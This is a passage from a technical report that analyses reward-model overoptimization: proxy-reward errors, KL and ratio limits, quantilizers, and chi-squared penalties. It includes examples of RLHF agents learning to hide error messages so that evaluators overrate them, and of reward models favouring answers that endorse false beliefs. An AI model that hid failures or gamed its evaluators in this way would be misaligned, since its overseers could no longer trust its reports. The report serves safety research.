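In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) solve a bounded case exactly. They assume that true utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the proxy reshuffles the scores without changing their distribution. The KL divergence then depends only on λ, which makes different reshufflings easy to compare. If m(u) is the true utility of responses with proxy score u, mean true utility is the average of m(u) weighted in proportion to exp(λu), so mistakes at high scores matter far more than mistakes at low ones. A proxy that ranks just the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL, even if it scores all the others wrongly. A proxy that is wrong at the top can look acceptable at small KL, but its win rate collapses as KL grows.

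The size of the collapse depends on which responses the proxy wrongly scores highest. In the paper's example of a proxy that is wrong at the top, the proxy reverses the order of the best fraction c of responses and ranks the rest correctly. The highest score then goes to a response with true utility 1 − c. If c is 10%, strong optimization ends at a true utility of 0.90, far above the base policy's average of 0.50. It ends below that average only if the reversal covers more than half of all responses. Confusing excellent answers with very good ones therefore lowers true utility only slightly. The collapse is much worse in the three-answer example because the worst answer gets the highest score.

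### Errors that average zero

In the footnote mentioned earlier, Kwa and colleagues show that a light-tailed reward error can average zero at every level of true utility and still make the highest scores unreliable. In their example, true utility V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The footnote gives 0 as the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as the threshold t rises, but the correct limit is 1.

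A response can score above a high threshold t in two ways. It can have a true utility of at least t and no error, with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). Or it can have a true utility between −1 and 1 and a large error, with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/8), ignoring terms that matter less as t grows. The second is far more likely, so almost every response above the threshold has a true utility between −1 and 1.

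Within that interval, a response with true utility v needs an error of at least t − v to reach the threshold t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8). A response with v = 1 is therefore more likely to reach it than one with v = 0, by a factor of about exp((2t − 1)/8), which grows without limit as t rises. As a result, the responses above the threshold concentrate just below V = 1. Numerical integration gives a mean true utility of 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.89 at t = 40.

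Exponential tilting leads to the same limit. Averaging over the error multiplies the weight of responses in the noisy interval by exp(2λ²), while the total weight of the remaining responses grows by a factor of at most exp(λ²/2). Within the interval, the factor exp(λV) then shifts weight toward the upper end.

The mistake does not affect the footnote's purpose. With an independent error of the same kind, true utility V would go to infinity, but here its limit is 1. If we move the noisy interval so that the error has variance 4 only when V lies between −3 and −2, the same argument gives a limit of −2, so optimization eventually pushes true utility below the base average of 0. The first steps of optimization still raise true utility, because the error averages zero at every level of V and therefore has zero covariance with it.

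Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded true utility and normal errors. If the error's standard deviation varies continuously with V and is largest at a single value, then m(u) approaches that value as u grows. This is because an extreme score is overwhelmingly likely to come from the responses with the most widely spread errors, whether those responses are good or bad. They tested this with simulated responses whose true utility had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In four of the six settings where worse responses had more widely spread errors, best-of-N showed a statistically supported decline in true utility by N = 512, and in the setting with the largest decline it did worse than random selection. One of the failing proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

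Independent errors are safer. Gui and colleagues find that, for bounded V, m(u) rises to the best possible value when errors are normal, levels off between the average and the best when they have exponential tails, and returns to the base average when they are heavy-tailed in the typical way.

### How many times true utility can turn

True utility has a single peak in the three-answer example, which makes the best λ easy to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) claims that this is the general pattern. Its Theorem 1 states that as optimization with best-of-N, exponential tilting or a similar method gets stronger, the mean of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once.

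A small example contradicts it. The scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with true utilities 0, 1, 0 and 1 and base probabilities proportional to 1, e⁻³, e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁷. The example satisfies the theorem's conditions. Under exponential tilting, mean true utility changes direction twice, rising from 0.05 to 0.91 at λ = 6, falling to 0.09 at λ = 12, then rising to 0.95 at λ = 18.

The proof relies on a variation-diminishing theorem. When a fixed function of the score is averaged over a family of distributions that moves steadily toward higher scores, the average changes sign no more often than the function does. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to the derivative of mean true reward, which for tilting is the average of V·(U − E_λ[U]). With V shifted to be non-negative, this expression changes sign once as U increases, so they conclude that the derivative changes sign at most once as λ increases. But the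 expression is not a fixed function, because E_λ[U] changes with λ. The theorem also preserves the order of signs, here negative and then positive. If the step were valid, true reward could fall and then rise, but it could never rise and then fall, which is the pattern the paper is meant to explain.

The conclusion does hold if m(u) has a single peak. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve never has more turning points than m. For tilting, the variation-diminishing theorem can be applied to m(u) − c, where c is any constant. This function does not depend on λ, and its sign changes at most twice, from negative to positive and back to negative. The mean true utility E_λ[V] can therefore cross any level c at most twice, first upward and then downward, so it has at most one peak. The counterexample does not meet the single-peak condition because its m rises, falls and rises again.

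Khalaf and colleagues also sort the possible outcomes by the slope of true utility at the lowest and highest scores. The slope at the highest scores determines whether true utility rises or falls under very strong best-of-N optimization, but the initial direction depends on all the responses, not just the slope at the lowest scores. For example, if mean true utility at position q is q² − 0.1q, it falls slightly among the lowest scores, so their classification predicts an initial decline. But mean true utility under best-of-N is N/(N + 2) − 0.1·N/(N + 1), which rises from N = 1 onward.

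Their experiments don't depend on the theorem. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among its top scores, where they reversed the relationship. True reward rose and then fell as N grew. They also trained small 44-million-parameter reward models on labels from a larger one. Some of these produced the same rise and fall, while others disagreed with the larger model so consistently that it was best not to optimize at all.

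### The measured rise and fall

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Because human labels would have cost too much, the study replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true utility. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-N with N up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

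The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

- best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

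Gold scores declined more slowly with larger proxies and were higher with more training data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Switching to a language model with 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, it fits the theory, since the penalized objective favours the policy with the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, which doesn't help once higher scores go to worse responses.

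#### What could explain the fall

Gao and colleagues show that an independent, normally distributed error would make the expected gold score rise in a straight line with the proxy score, so such an error can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In this report's terms, m(u) rises over the familiar range and bends beyond it, which makes error and true utility dependent.

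Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence between the error and true utility, rather than heavy-tailed error, as the explanation. A gold score clearly below the base policy's level would show dependence, because independent error cannot push true utility below that level. The fitted curves eventually fall below it without limit, but they were fitted to a limited range, so they are weak evidence about what happens far outside that range.

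This experiment could not detect responses that mislead the judges, because the gold model's scores were the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup doesn't capture the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

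#### Later measurements

The same pattern appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-N formula, fits about equally well, so these data support the rise and fall in true quality more than any particular equation.

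Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale to measure the benefit of more preference data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold score reached by best-of-N grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and exponential tilting gave the same pattern. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

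The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a model in which responses outside the preference data are average in expectation. That model can explain why gains run out, but it gives no reason to expect the highest-scoring responses to be worse than average. Their main measurements use the best gold score for each proxy, so they don't show how far true utility falls beyond the peak.

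### How often real reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures on tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the highest scores were rare, and all of them were in code generation.

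They also generated 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, there was no statistically supported decline in accuracy with any of them. When they were given only the answer, accuracy declined with one model, Tulu, on one of the benchmarks. It peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256, and answers in the top 1% of scores were correct less often than the average answer. The decline was no longer significant when the researchers put a placeholder in place of the question, so missing information alone doesn't explain it.

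These results count against the idea that ordinary reward models usually fail at their highest scores, at least when answers are easy to check and optimization is mild. They cannot rule out rarer failures. The misleading answer from the three-answer example would appear in only about 3% of sets of 32 responses.

Gui and colleagues also tested a warning sign, namely the mean true utility of the highest-scoring responses minus the overall mean. When this difference was negative on one half of the data, limiting N reliably helped on the other half. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted the benefit about as well, so standard metrics can reveal failures that are common enough to appear in small samples. Both measures require labelled outcomes, and the labels must be correct for the highest-scoring responses in particular.

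*CriticHack* (2026) also reports this kind of failure in Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots at work. Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, but on a drawer task its success detector accepted a larger share of attempts on the wrong object than of real successes. Optimizing against Robometer could raise both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures, so a developer who tracked only successes would have seen steady improvement.

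## How much harm a limited KL divergence allows

A harmful response with a high score does little damage if the policy almost never gives it. Making it common increases the KL divergence, so a limit on the divergence also limits how common the response can become, though this limit is fairly loose for rare events.

### The KL cost of making a rare event common

Suppose an event, such as misleading the reader, has probability p under the base policy and q under the trained policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

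q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

A policy achieves this minimum by multiplying the probability of every response in the event by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Any further change increases the KL divergence. The table gives the minimum KL divergence in nats.

| Base probability p | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
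| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 27.6 |

The KL divergence needed to raise an event's probability to a given level grows only logarithmically with the event's rarity. If the event is a million times rarer to begin with, making it certain takes 13.8 more nats, but raising its probability to 1% takes only 0.14 more.

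Here p is the probability of the whole event, which may include a vast number of texts. A policy that always produced the exact token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search would need a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats. Misleading the reader requires much less because so many different texts can do it.

The strongest best-of-N optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats. A policy with that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%, and that of a one-in-a-trillion event to about 39%. Best-of-60,000 also has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, but it cannot raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event above 6%. Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore allow very different amounts of harm.

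Averages can also make a large divergence look small. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so 0.028 nats per token adds up to 14 nats over 500 tokens. Training also averages the divergence over prompts. If a policy matches the base policy on all but one prompt in 1,000, and on that prompt always gives a response that the base policy gives one time in a million, its average divergence is only 0.014 nats.

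These figures assume that all of the policy's divergence goes toward making the harmful event more likely. Under exponential tilting, the reward determines which responses become more likely. If the harmful responses outscore all the others by a fixed margin, a one-in-a-million event reaches a probability of one half when the margin is about 13.8β, or 1.4 points of reward if β = 0.1. At margins well below that, the event stays uncommon.

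The figures in the table apply with or without a KL penalty, since they depend only on the divergence the policy reaches. A developer who drops the penalty but stops training early may end up with less divergence than one who keeps a weak penalty and trains longer.

### Bounded and unbounded harm

Suppose that true utility always lies within a range of width R. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that its mean can change by at most

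R·√(KL/2).

This bound holds however error and true utility depend on each other. If R = 6, for example, then 0.02 nats can lower mean true utility by at most 0.6, and 0.0002 nats by at most 0.06. So when harm is bounded, the loss goes to zero as KL does. The guarantee has little value at the divergences that strong optimization reaches, because beyond 2 nats the bound is larger than R and no longer limits the change in mean true utility.

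A bounded harm can also be very large. If a one-in-a-million event causes a loss of a million units, its expected loss under the base policy is one unit per response. Raising its probability to 1% increases the expected loss to 10,000 units and requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats.

The loss in mean true utility vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero, even if harm is unbounded, as long as the lower tail of true utility is light. If true utility is normal, a divergence of 0.01 nats can lower its mean by at most 0.14 standard deviations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes a light upper tail, which only limits how far mean true utility can rise, and Kwa and colleagues describe the true utility of their low-KL, high-reward policies as "undetermined".

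#### A harm that grows with the error

An error with a Pareto distribution of shape 3 shows what can happen when the lower tail is heavy. Let

P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1,

and suppose that V = −X/2 whenever X is above some high level. In that region the proxy reward is U = V + X = X/2, so the responses with the highest scores do the most harm. Below it, the proxy can be as accurate as the distribution of X allows.

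Now choose a threshold t in the harmful region, and raise the probability of errors above t from 1/t³ to 1/t. The mean error above t is 1.5t, so the mean true utility there is −0.75t. Giving these responses a total probability of 1/t lowers E[V] by about 0.75, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is about

(2·log t − 1)/t,

which goes to zero as t rises. The loss doesn't shrink, because the responses become more harmful as fast as they become rarer.

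The loss can also grow without limit. If the policy moves a probability of 1/t^0.8 instead of 1/t, E[V] falls by about 0.75·t^0.2, and the divergence still goes to zero as t grows.

| Threshold t | KL when moving 1/t | Change in E[V] | KL when moving 1/t^0.8 | Change in E[V] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | −0.75 | 0.057 | −3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | −0.75 | 0.002 | −7.5 |
| 10 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.75 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | −75 |

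Kwa and colleagues use the same 1/t^0.8 rate to illustrate how the mean of a heavy-tailed variable can rise without limit as KL divergence goes to zero. The calculation here adds a harm that grows with that variable. Kwa told a reader that if utility and error are both heavy-tailed, KL divergence places basically no restriction on the expected value of either. So if the heavy tail of V consists of harms, E[V] can go to minus infinity, as in the last column.

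A fixed KL target may push a policy toward more extreme exploits of the reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. It gains more reward at the same KL by making the exploits more extreme and either exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. More extreme exploits may be no worse than mild ones if harm is bounded, but in the Pareto example harm grows in proportion to how extreme they are.

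The example shows what a KL limit permits, not evidence that real harms grow with the error. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had approximately light-tailed scores, so U = X/2 with a Pareto error describes them poorly. This setup is more plausible when the reward is a quantity in the outside world. Kwa and colleagues cite a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

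### Capping the probability ratio

At t = 1,000, the Pareto construction that moves 1/t multiplies the probability of extreme errors by a million. KL divergence allows this because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, and only one response in 1,000 has the large ratio. A stricter rule limits the ratio itself. If the trained policy gives no response more than M times its base probability, then for any harm c(y) that is never negative,

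E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ M·Σ π₀(y)·c(y) = M·E₀[c].

Expected harm is at most M times the base policy's expected harm. This bound doesn't require independence or light tails, and it holds even if every harmful response has a top score.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule on this principle. Her *quantilizer* ranks the options in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost.

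In the Pareto example, suppose V = −X/2 for every response, so the base policy's mean true utility is −0.75. With a ratio cap of 10, the most harmful policy puts all its probability on the worst 10% of responses, and its mean true utility is about −1.6. The general guarantee gives a lower bound of only −7.5. Without the cap, mean true utility has no lower bound under any KL limit above zero, however small.

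Capping the ratio at M also caps the KL divergence at log M, but a KL limit doesn't cap the ratio. In the earlier example of a misleading answer given once in 1,000 responses, exponential tilting had lowered mean true utility to −0.62 by the time the KL divergence reached 1.9 nats. A 0.1-quantilizer has a larger KL divergence, 2.3 nats, but its mean true utility is 0.94.

Some familiar methods also cap the ratio. Best-of-N caps it at N, so its expected harm is at most N times the base policy's. If the proxy reward lies in a range of width R, exponential tilting caps the ratio at exp(λR). Clipping the proxy reward therefore limits expected harm even if the harm has a heavy tail, although the limit becomes very loose as λ grows.

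#### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which assumptions about the error justify a quantilizer. In the notation used here, if the proxy never underrates a response, so that X ≥ 0, then

E_q[V] ≥ E_q[U] − E₀[X]/q,

where E_q is the quantilizer's average. The average error under the base policy is all that matters, not where the errors occur. *Another view of quantilizers* describes the same situation as a contest with an adversary. The designer knows that the proxy is fairly accurate on average under the base policy, while the adversary decides which responses it overrates. With a suitable q, a quantilizer is the best defence.

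The guarantee disappears if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden harm of 1,000, so the two cancel on average. If the harmful responses are all in the top 10% by proxy reward and the beneficial ones are all outside it, a 0.1-quantilizer gives harmful responses 10% of the time and never gives the beneficial ones, for an average loss of 100. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization of the proxy gives the best guarantee.

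*When to use quantilization* suggests that the unlimited case is the realistic one for a fully general autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have large and complicated effects later. A narrower task may satisfy the assumption that the proxy never underrates. The post leaves open whether quantilizers are useful on important real tasks, and says that experiments are needed to find out.

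Carey's experiments gave mixed results. They used records of people playing three simple games with a flawed proxy reward. In one game, the goal was to move a simulated hopping robot forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the optimizer made the robot lean and it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the gap.

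Ratio caps also loosen over repeated decisions. Six consecutive choices, each with a cap of 10, can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by a million. The same problem arises if a developer caps the ratio for each token instead of for the whole response. A cap of 1.03 per token allows a factor of about 2.6 million over 500 tokens. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step decisions under an independence assumption about the costs, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy.

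A strict cap restricts excellent responses as much as harmful ones. With a cap of 10, a brilliant answer that the base policy gives once in a million times can appear at most once in 100,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization for a similar reason, arguing that they would weaken an agent's planning in general and are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify their drawbacks.

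### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between limiting the average log-ratio and capping the largest ratio. It averages the ratio itself over the trained policy's responses:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1.

Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% requires a χ² divergence of about 100 and a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Raising it to one half requires a χ² divergence of about 250,000 and a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, so χ² increases far more steeply as the event becomes common.

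By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of any quantity changes by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. A small χ² therefore means a small loss of true utility, even when V has a heavy lower tail, if V has finite variance. In the Pareto example, χ² is about t when the policy moves a probability of 1/t, so χ² goes to infinity as t grows, while KL goes to zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to guarantee an improvement. Let r be the correlation between true utility and proxy reward under the base policy, with r > 0, and let ΔV and ΔU be the changes in their means. Their Theorem 5.1 is

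ΔV/SD(V) ≥ (1/r)·[ΔU/SD(U) − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The standard deviations are also those under the base policy. The proof uses the part of the proxy that a linear fit to true utility leaves unexplained. In standardized units this part has variance 1 − r², so reweighting the responses can raise its mean by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any larger rise in the proxy must come with a rise in true utility. The theorem holds for any form of dependence between the proxy and true utility, even among the highest scores.

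For the misleading answer, the theorem's lower bound is close to the actual change in true utility. At λ = 3, the bound is a rise of 0.25, and the actual rise is 0.27. At λ = 4, the bound is −0.12, and true utility falls by 0.12.

r is hard to know because the developer must estimate it from labelled responses, and even a sample of 1,000 may not include the misleading answer. If it doesn't, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would give no regularization. Rare errors at the top are therefore a problem for the guarantee as well as for the reward model.

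Even with the correct r, the theorem may not guarantee any improvement over the base policy. The base policy always has a lower limit of zero, so a policy that maximizes the limit can't be worse than the base policy. But for any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where a better policy exists, yet no policy has a lower limit above zero.

#### Tasks with many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to a policy's *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions it encounters over time. For a chatbot giving a single response, this is equivalent to comparing response distributions, but in longer tasks, small differences in each action can lead to very different situations. In one of their simulations, a policy controls insulin doses for patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy can give slightly less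 insulin at each step, stay close to the base policy in its actions, and still take glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

The insulin results support this. On a scale where higher is better, the base policy scored −72.6 and unrestricted optimization of the proxy scored −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while penalties on the occupancy measure gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ². Most of the gain came from penalizing divergence in the occupancy measure instead of in actions, and replacing KL with χ² added little. In a simulation of pandemic policy, a KL penalty on the occupancy measure gave the best result.

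They also tested RLHF, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and optimization without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. A KL penalty gave 16.81 and a χ² penalty 16.94. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs, so it is weak evidence that χ² is better for language models, though the χ² runs varied less. Both penalized scores use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not normally measure.

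Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result also applies to a KL penalty on the occupancy measure. Comparing the situations that policies reach addresses the problem of small actions with large consequences, but the KL penalty can still be small when a policy reaches extreme situations only rarely.

### What a catastrophe would require

Negative dependence shows how training can lower true utility. To conclude that training could cause a catastrophe, one would also have to establish the following:

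1. The highest-scoring responses do serious harm. If they are merely less good than their scores suggest, optimization wastes effort or returns true utility to the base level.
2. The base policy gives these responses enough probability for the available KL divergence to make them likely, and training actually finds them. Ten nats could make a one-in-a-trillion response common in principle, but a training run that drew a billion independent samples from the base policy would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Training could still approach it gradually, by first reinforcing similar responses that are less rare.
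3. The loss is very large, either because one response can do immense damage or because a smaller harm occurs on a huge scale. A 1% failure rate over a million responses means 10,000 failures.
4. Nobody corrects the problem in time. Frequent, visible failures give developers many chances to notice, so the harm must be hard to see, or so quick and irreversible that the first few cases are enough.

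The mathematics so far concerns the first two conditions and shows only what would follow if the reward model had certain errors. The size of the loss and the chance of correcting it depend on what the system can do and who is monitoring the system.

#### Would developers notice the outliers?

An early reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart* objected that heavy-tailed failures should be easy to catch. Training would probably have to sample some responses with extreme rewards to produce a policy that occasionally gives them. If those rewards were high enough to change the policy despite the responses' rarity, they would be obvious outliers. The reader allowed for one exception, though it is much more specific and speculative, in which a model learns to pursue reward for its own sake, works out how the reward function operates, and produces an extreme response that never occurred in training.

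Kwa called the criticism fair and revised the text to say that such policies could be "difficult", rather than "impossible", to detect from their actions. He was mainly concerned about future forms of reinforcement learning that optimize better in situations the model has never directly seen, or that are too opaque for people to inspect the rewards. He had no particular sense that the field was moving in that direction.

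The objection is strong against the Pareto example. At t = 1,000, each damaging response has a proxy reward above 500, so even a crude alarm on the reward would catch it. The objection is much weaker when scores are bounded. The misleading answer in the earlier example scores 2, compared with 1 for a good answer, which would not look suspicious in a training log. Its true utility of −5 is extreme, but the developer doesn't observe true utility, so a person would have to read the answer and recognize that it was misleading.

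## Why misleading an evaluator can earn the highest scores

The earlier examples assumed that a misleading answer could outscore every honest one. Whether real evaluators score answers this way depends on what they can see, what they tend to like, and what a system gives up to impress them.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, yet the user still clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such ratings. In their model, the evaluator sees only traces of what a system did, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Faced with two pieces of work, the evaluator prefers the first with a probability that depends on the difference in expected value.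 Leaving out a scale factor, this is the standard Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−difference)).

Suppose the developer trains a reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same observations, the reward model learns U, the value the work appears to the evaluator to have. The work's actual value is V, and the evaluator's overestimate is X = U − V.

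Lang and colleagues split X into an overestimation error, max(0, X), and an underestimation error, max(0, −X). A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its average proxy reward are both higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In a different failure, which they call *overjustification*, the policy reduces underestimation but loses true utility by doing so. They give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

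Their Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that maximizes proxy reward with one that maximizes true utility. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the proxy-maximizing policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Switching to it from the utility-maximizing policy raises the average proxy reward U and lowers the average true utility V, so the average of X = U − V must rise. That average equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the overestimation error must have risen, the underestimation error must have fallen, or both.

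#### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point.

The evaluator sees only the log. If the log reports the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the silent log at −2. An openly logged failure is worth −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding the failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the actual total by 1. If the installation succeeds half the time, the three options compare as follows.

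| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors whenever the evaluator thinks the probability that a log showing no errors conceals a failure is below 5/6. In simulations, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

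The theorem measures the loss against the best possible policy, not the base policy. Suppose the base policy stops 40% of the time, logs errors 50% and hides them 10%, for an average true value of 2.45. Exponential tilting raises this average to about 3.33 near λ = 0.8. As λ increases further, the policy converges on hiding errors and the average falls towards 3, which is still better for the user than the base policy.

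The companion example can end worse. The agent can install NumPy, a Python package, and only a failed installation leaves a message in the log. An evaluator who sees no message is 90% sure that the installation succeeded. Not trying is worth 1 point but looks worth 5.5, while an attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 3 but looks worth 2.75. If the base policy mixes these two options, every increase in λ moves probability from attempting the installation to not trying, so true utility falls from the start.

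#### Suspicion that keeps up with the policy

These results require an evaluator whose beliefs lag behind the policy. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure. An evaluator who learned this would be certain that a silent log meant failure, and hiding errors would no longer raise the score. Lang and colleagues show that the average proxy reward equals the average true utility if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, though they call that case unrealistic.

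An overly suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence about CUDA hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then favours an openly logged attempt, which is worth −2.5 on average.

### Preferences that raters share

An evaluator who sees everything may still prefer the wrong response. Shapira and colleagues trace how such a preference gets from the comparisons into the reward model. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and call a pair of responses mixed if one endorses the belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing response. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds,

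B = average of log[P/(1 − P)],

where the base policy determines how much each response counts within its group.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If this model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the data are unlimited, and the reward model is flexible enough, B equals the average score of endorsing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. Endorsing responses therefore score higher on average exactly when B is positive (Theorem 4).

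A slight preference can cause a large shift. If raters prefer endorsement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the scores differ in no other way, tilting at λ = 5 multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

Real preferences may not fit the model. Theorem 5 covers this case by assuming that the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and that they differ by ε on average. The average score gap is then at least

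B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the amount subtracted is 0.22, so a uniform 60% preference would still guarantee that endorsement scores higher. When the fit is poor, the learned gap can have the opposite sign from B. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-response case where B is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07.

#### When a majority preference is not sufficient

Even when raters prefer endorsement in most comparisons, the resulting reward model can score corrections higher on average. Suppose 90% of endorsing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something plainly dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Endorsement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is −0.09 because the rare dangerous responses lower it more than the others raise it.

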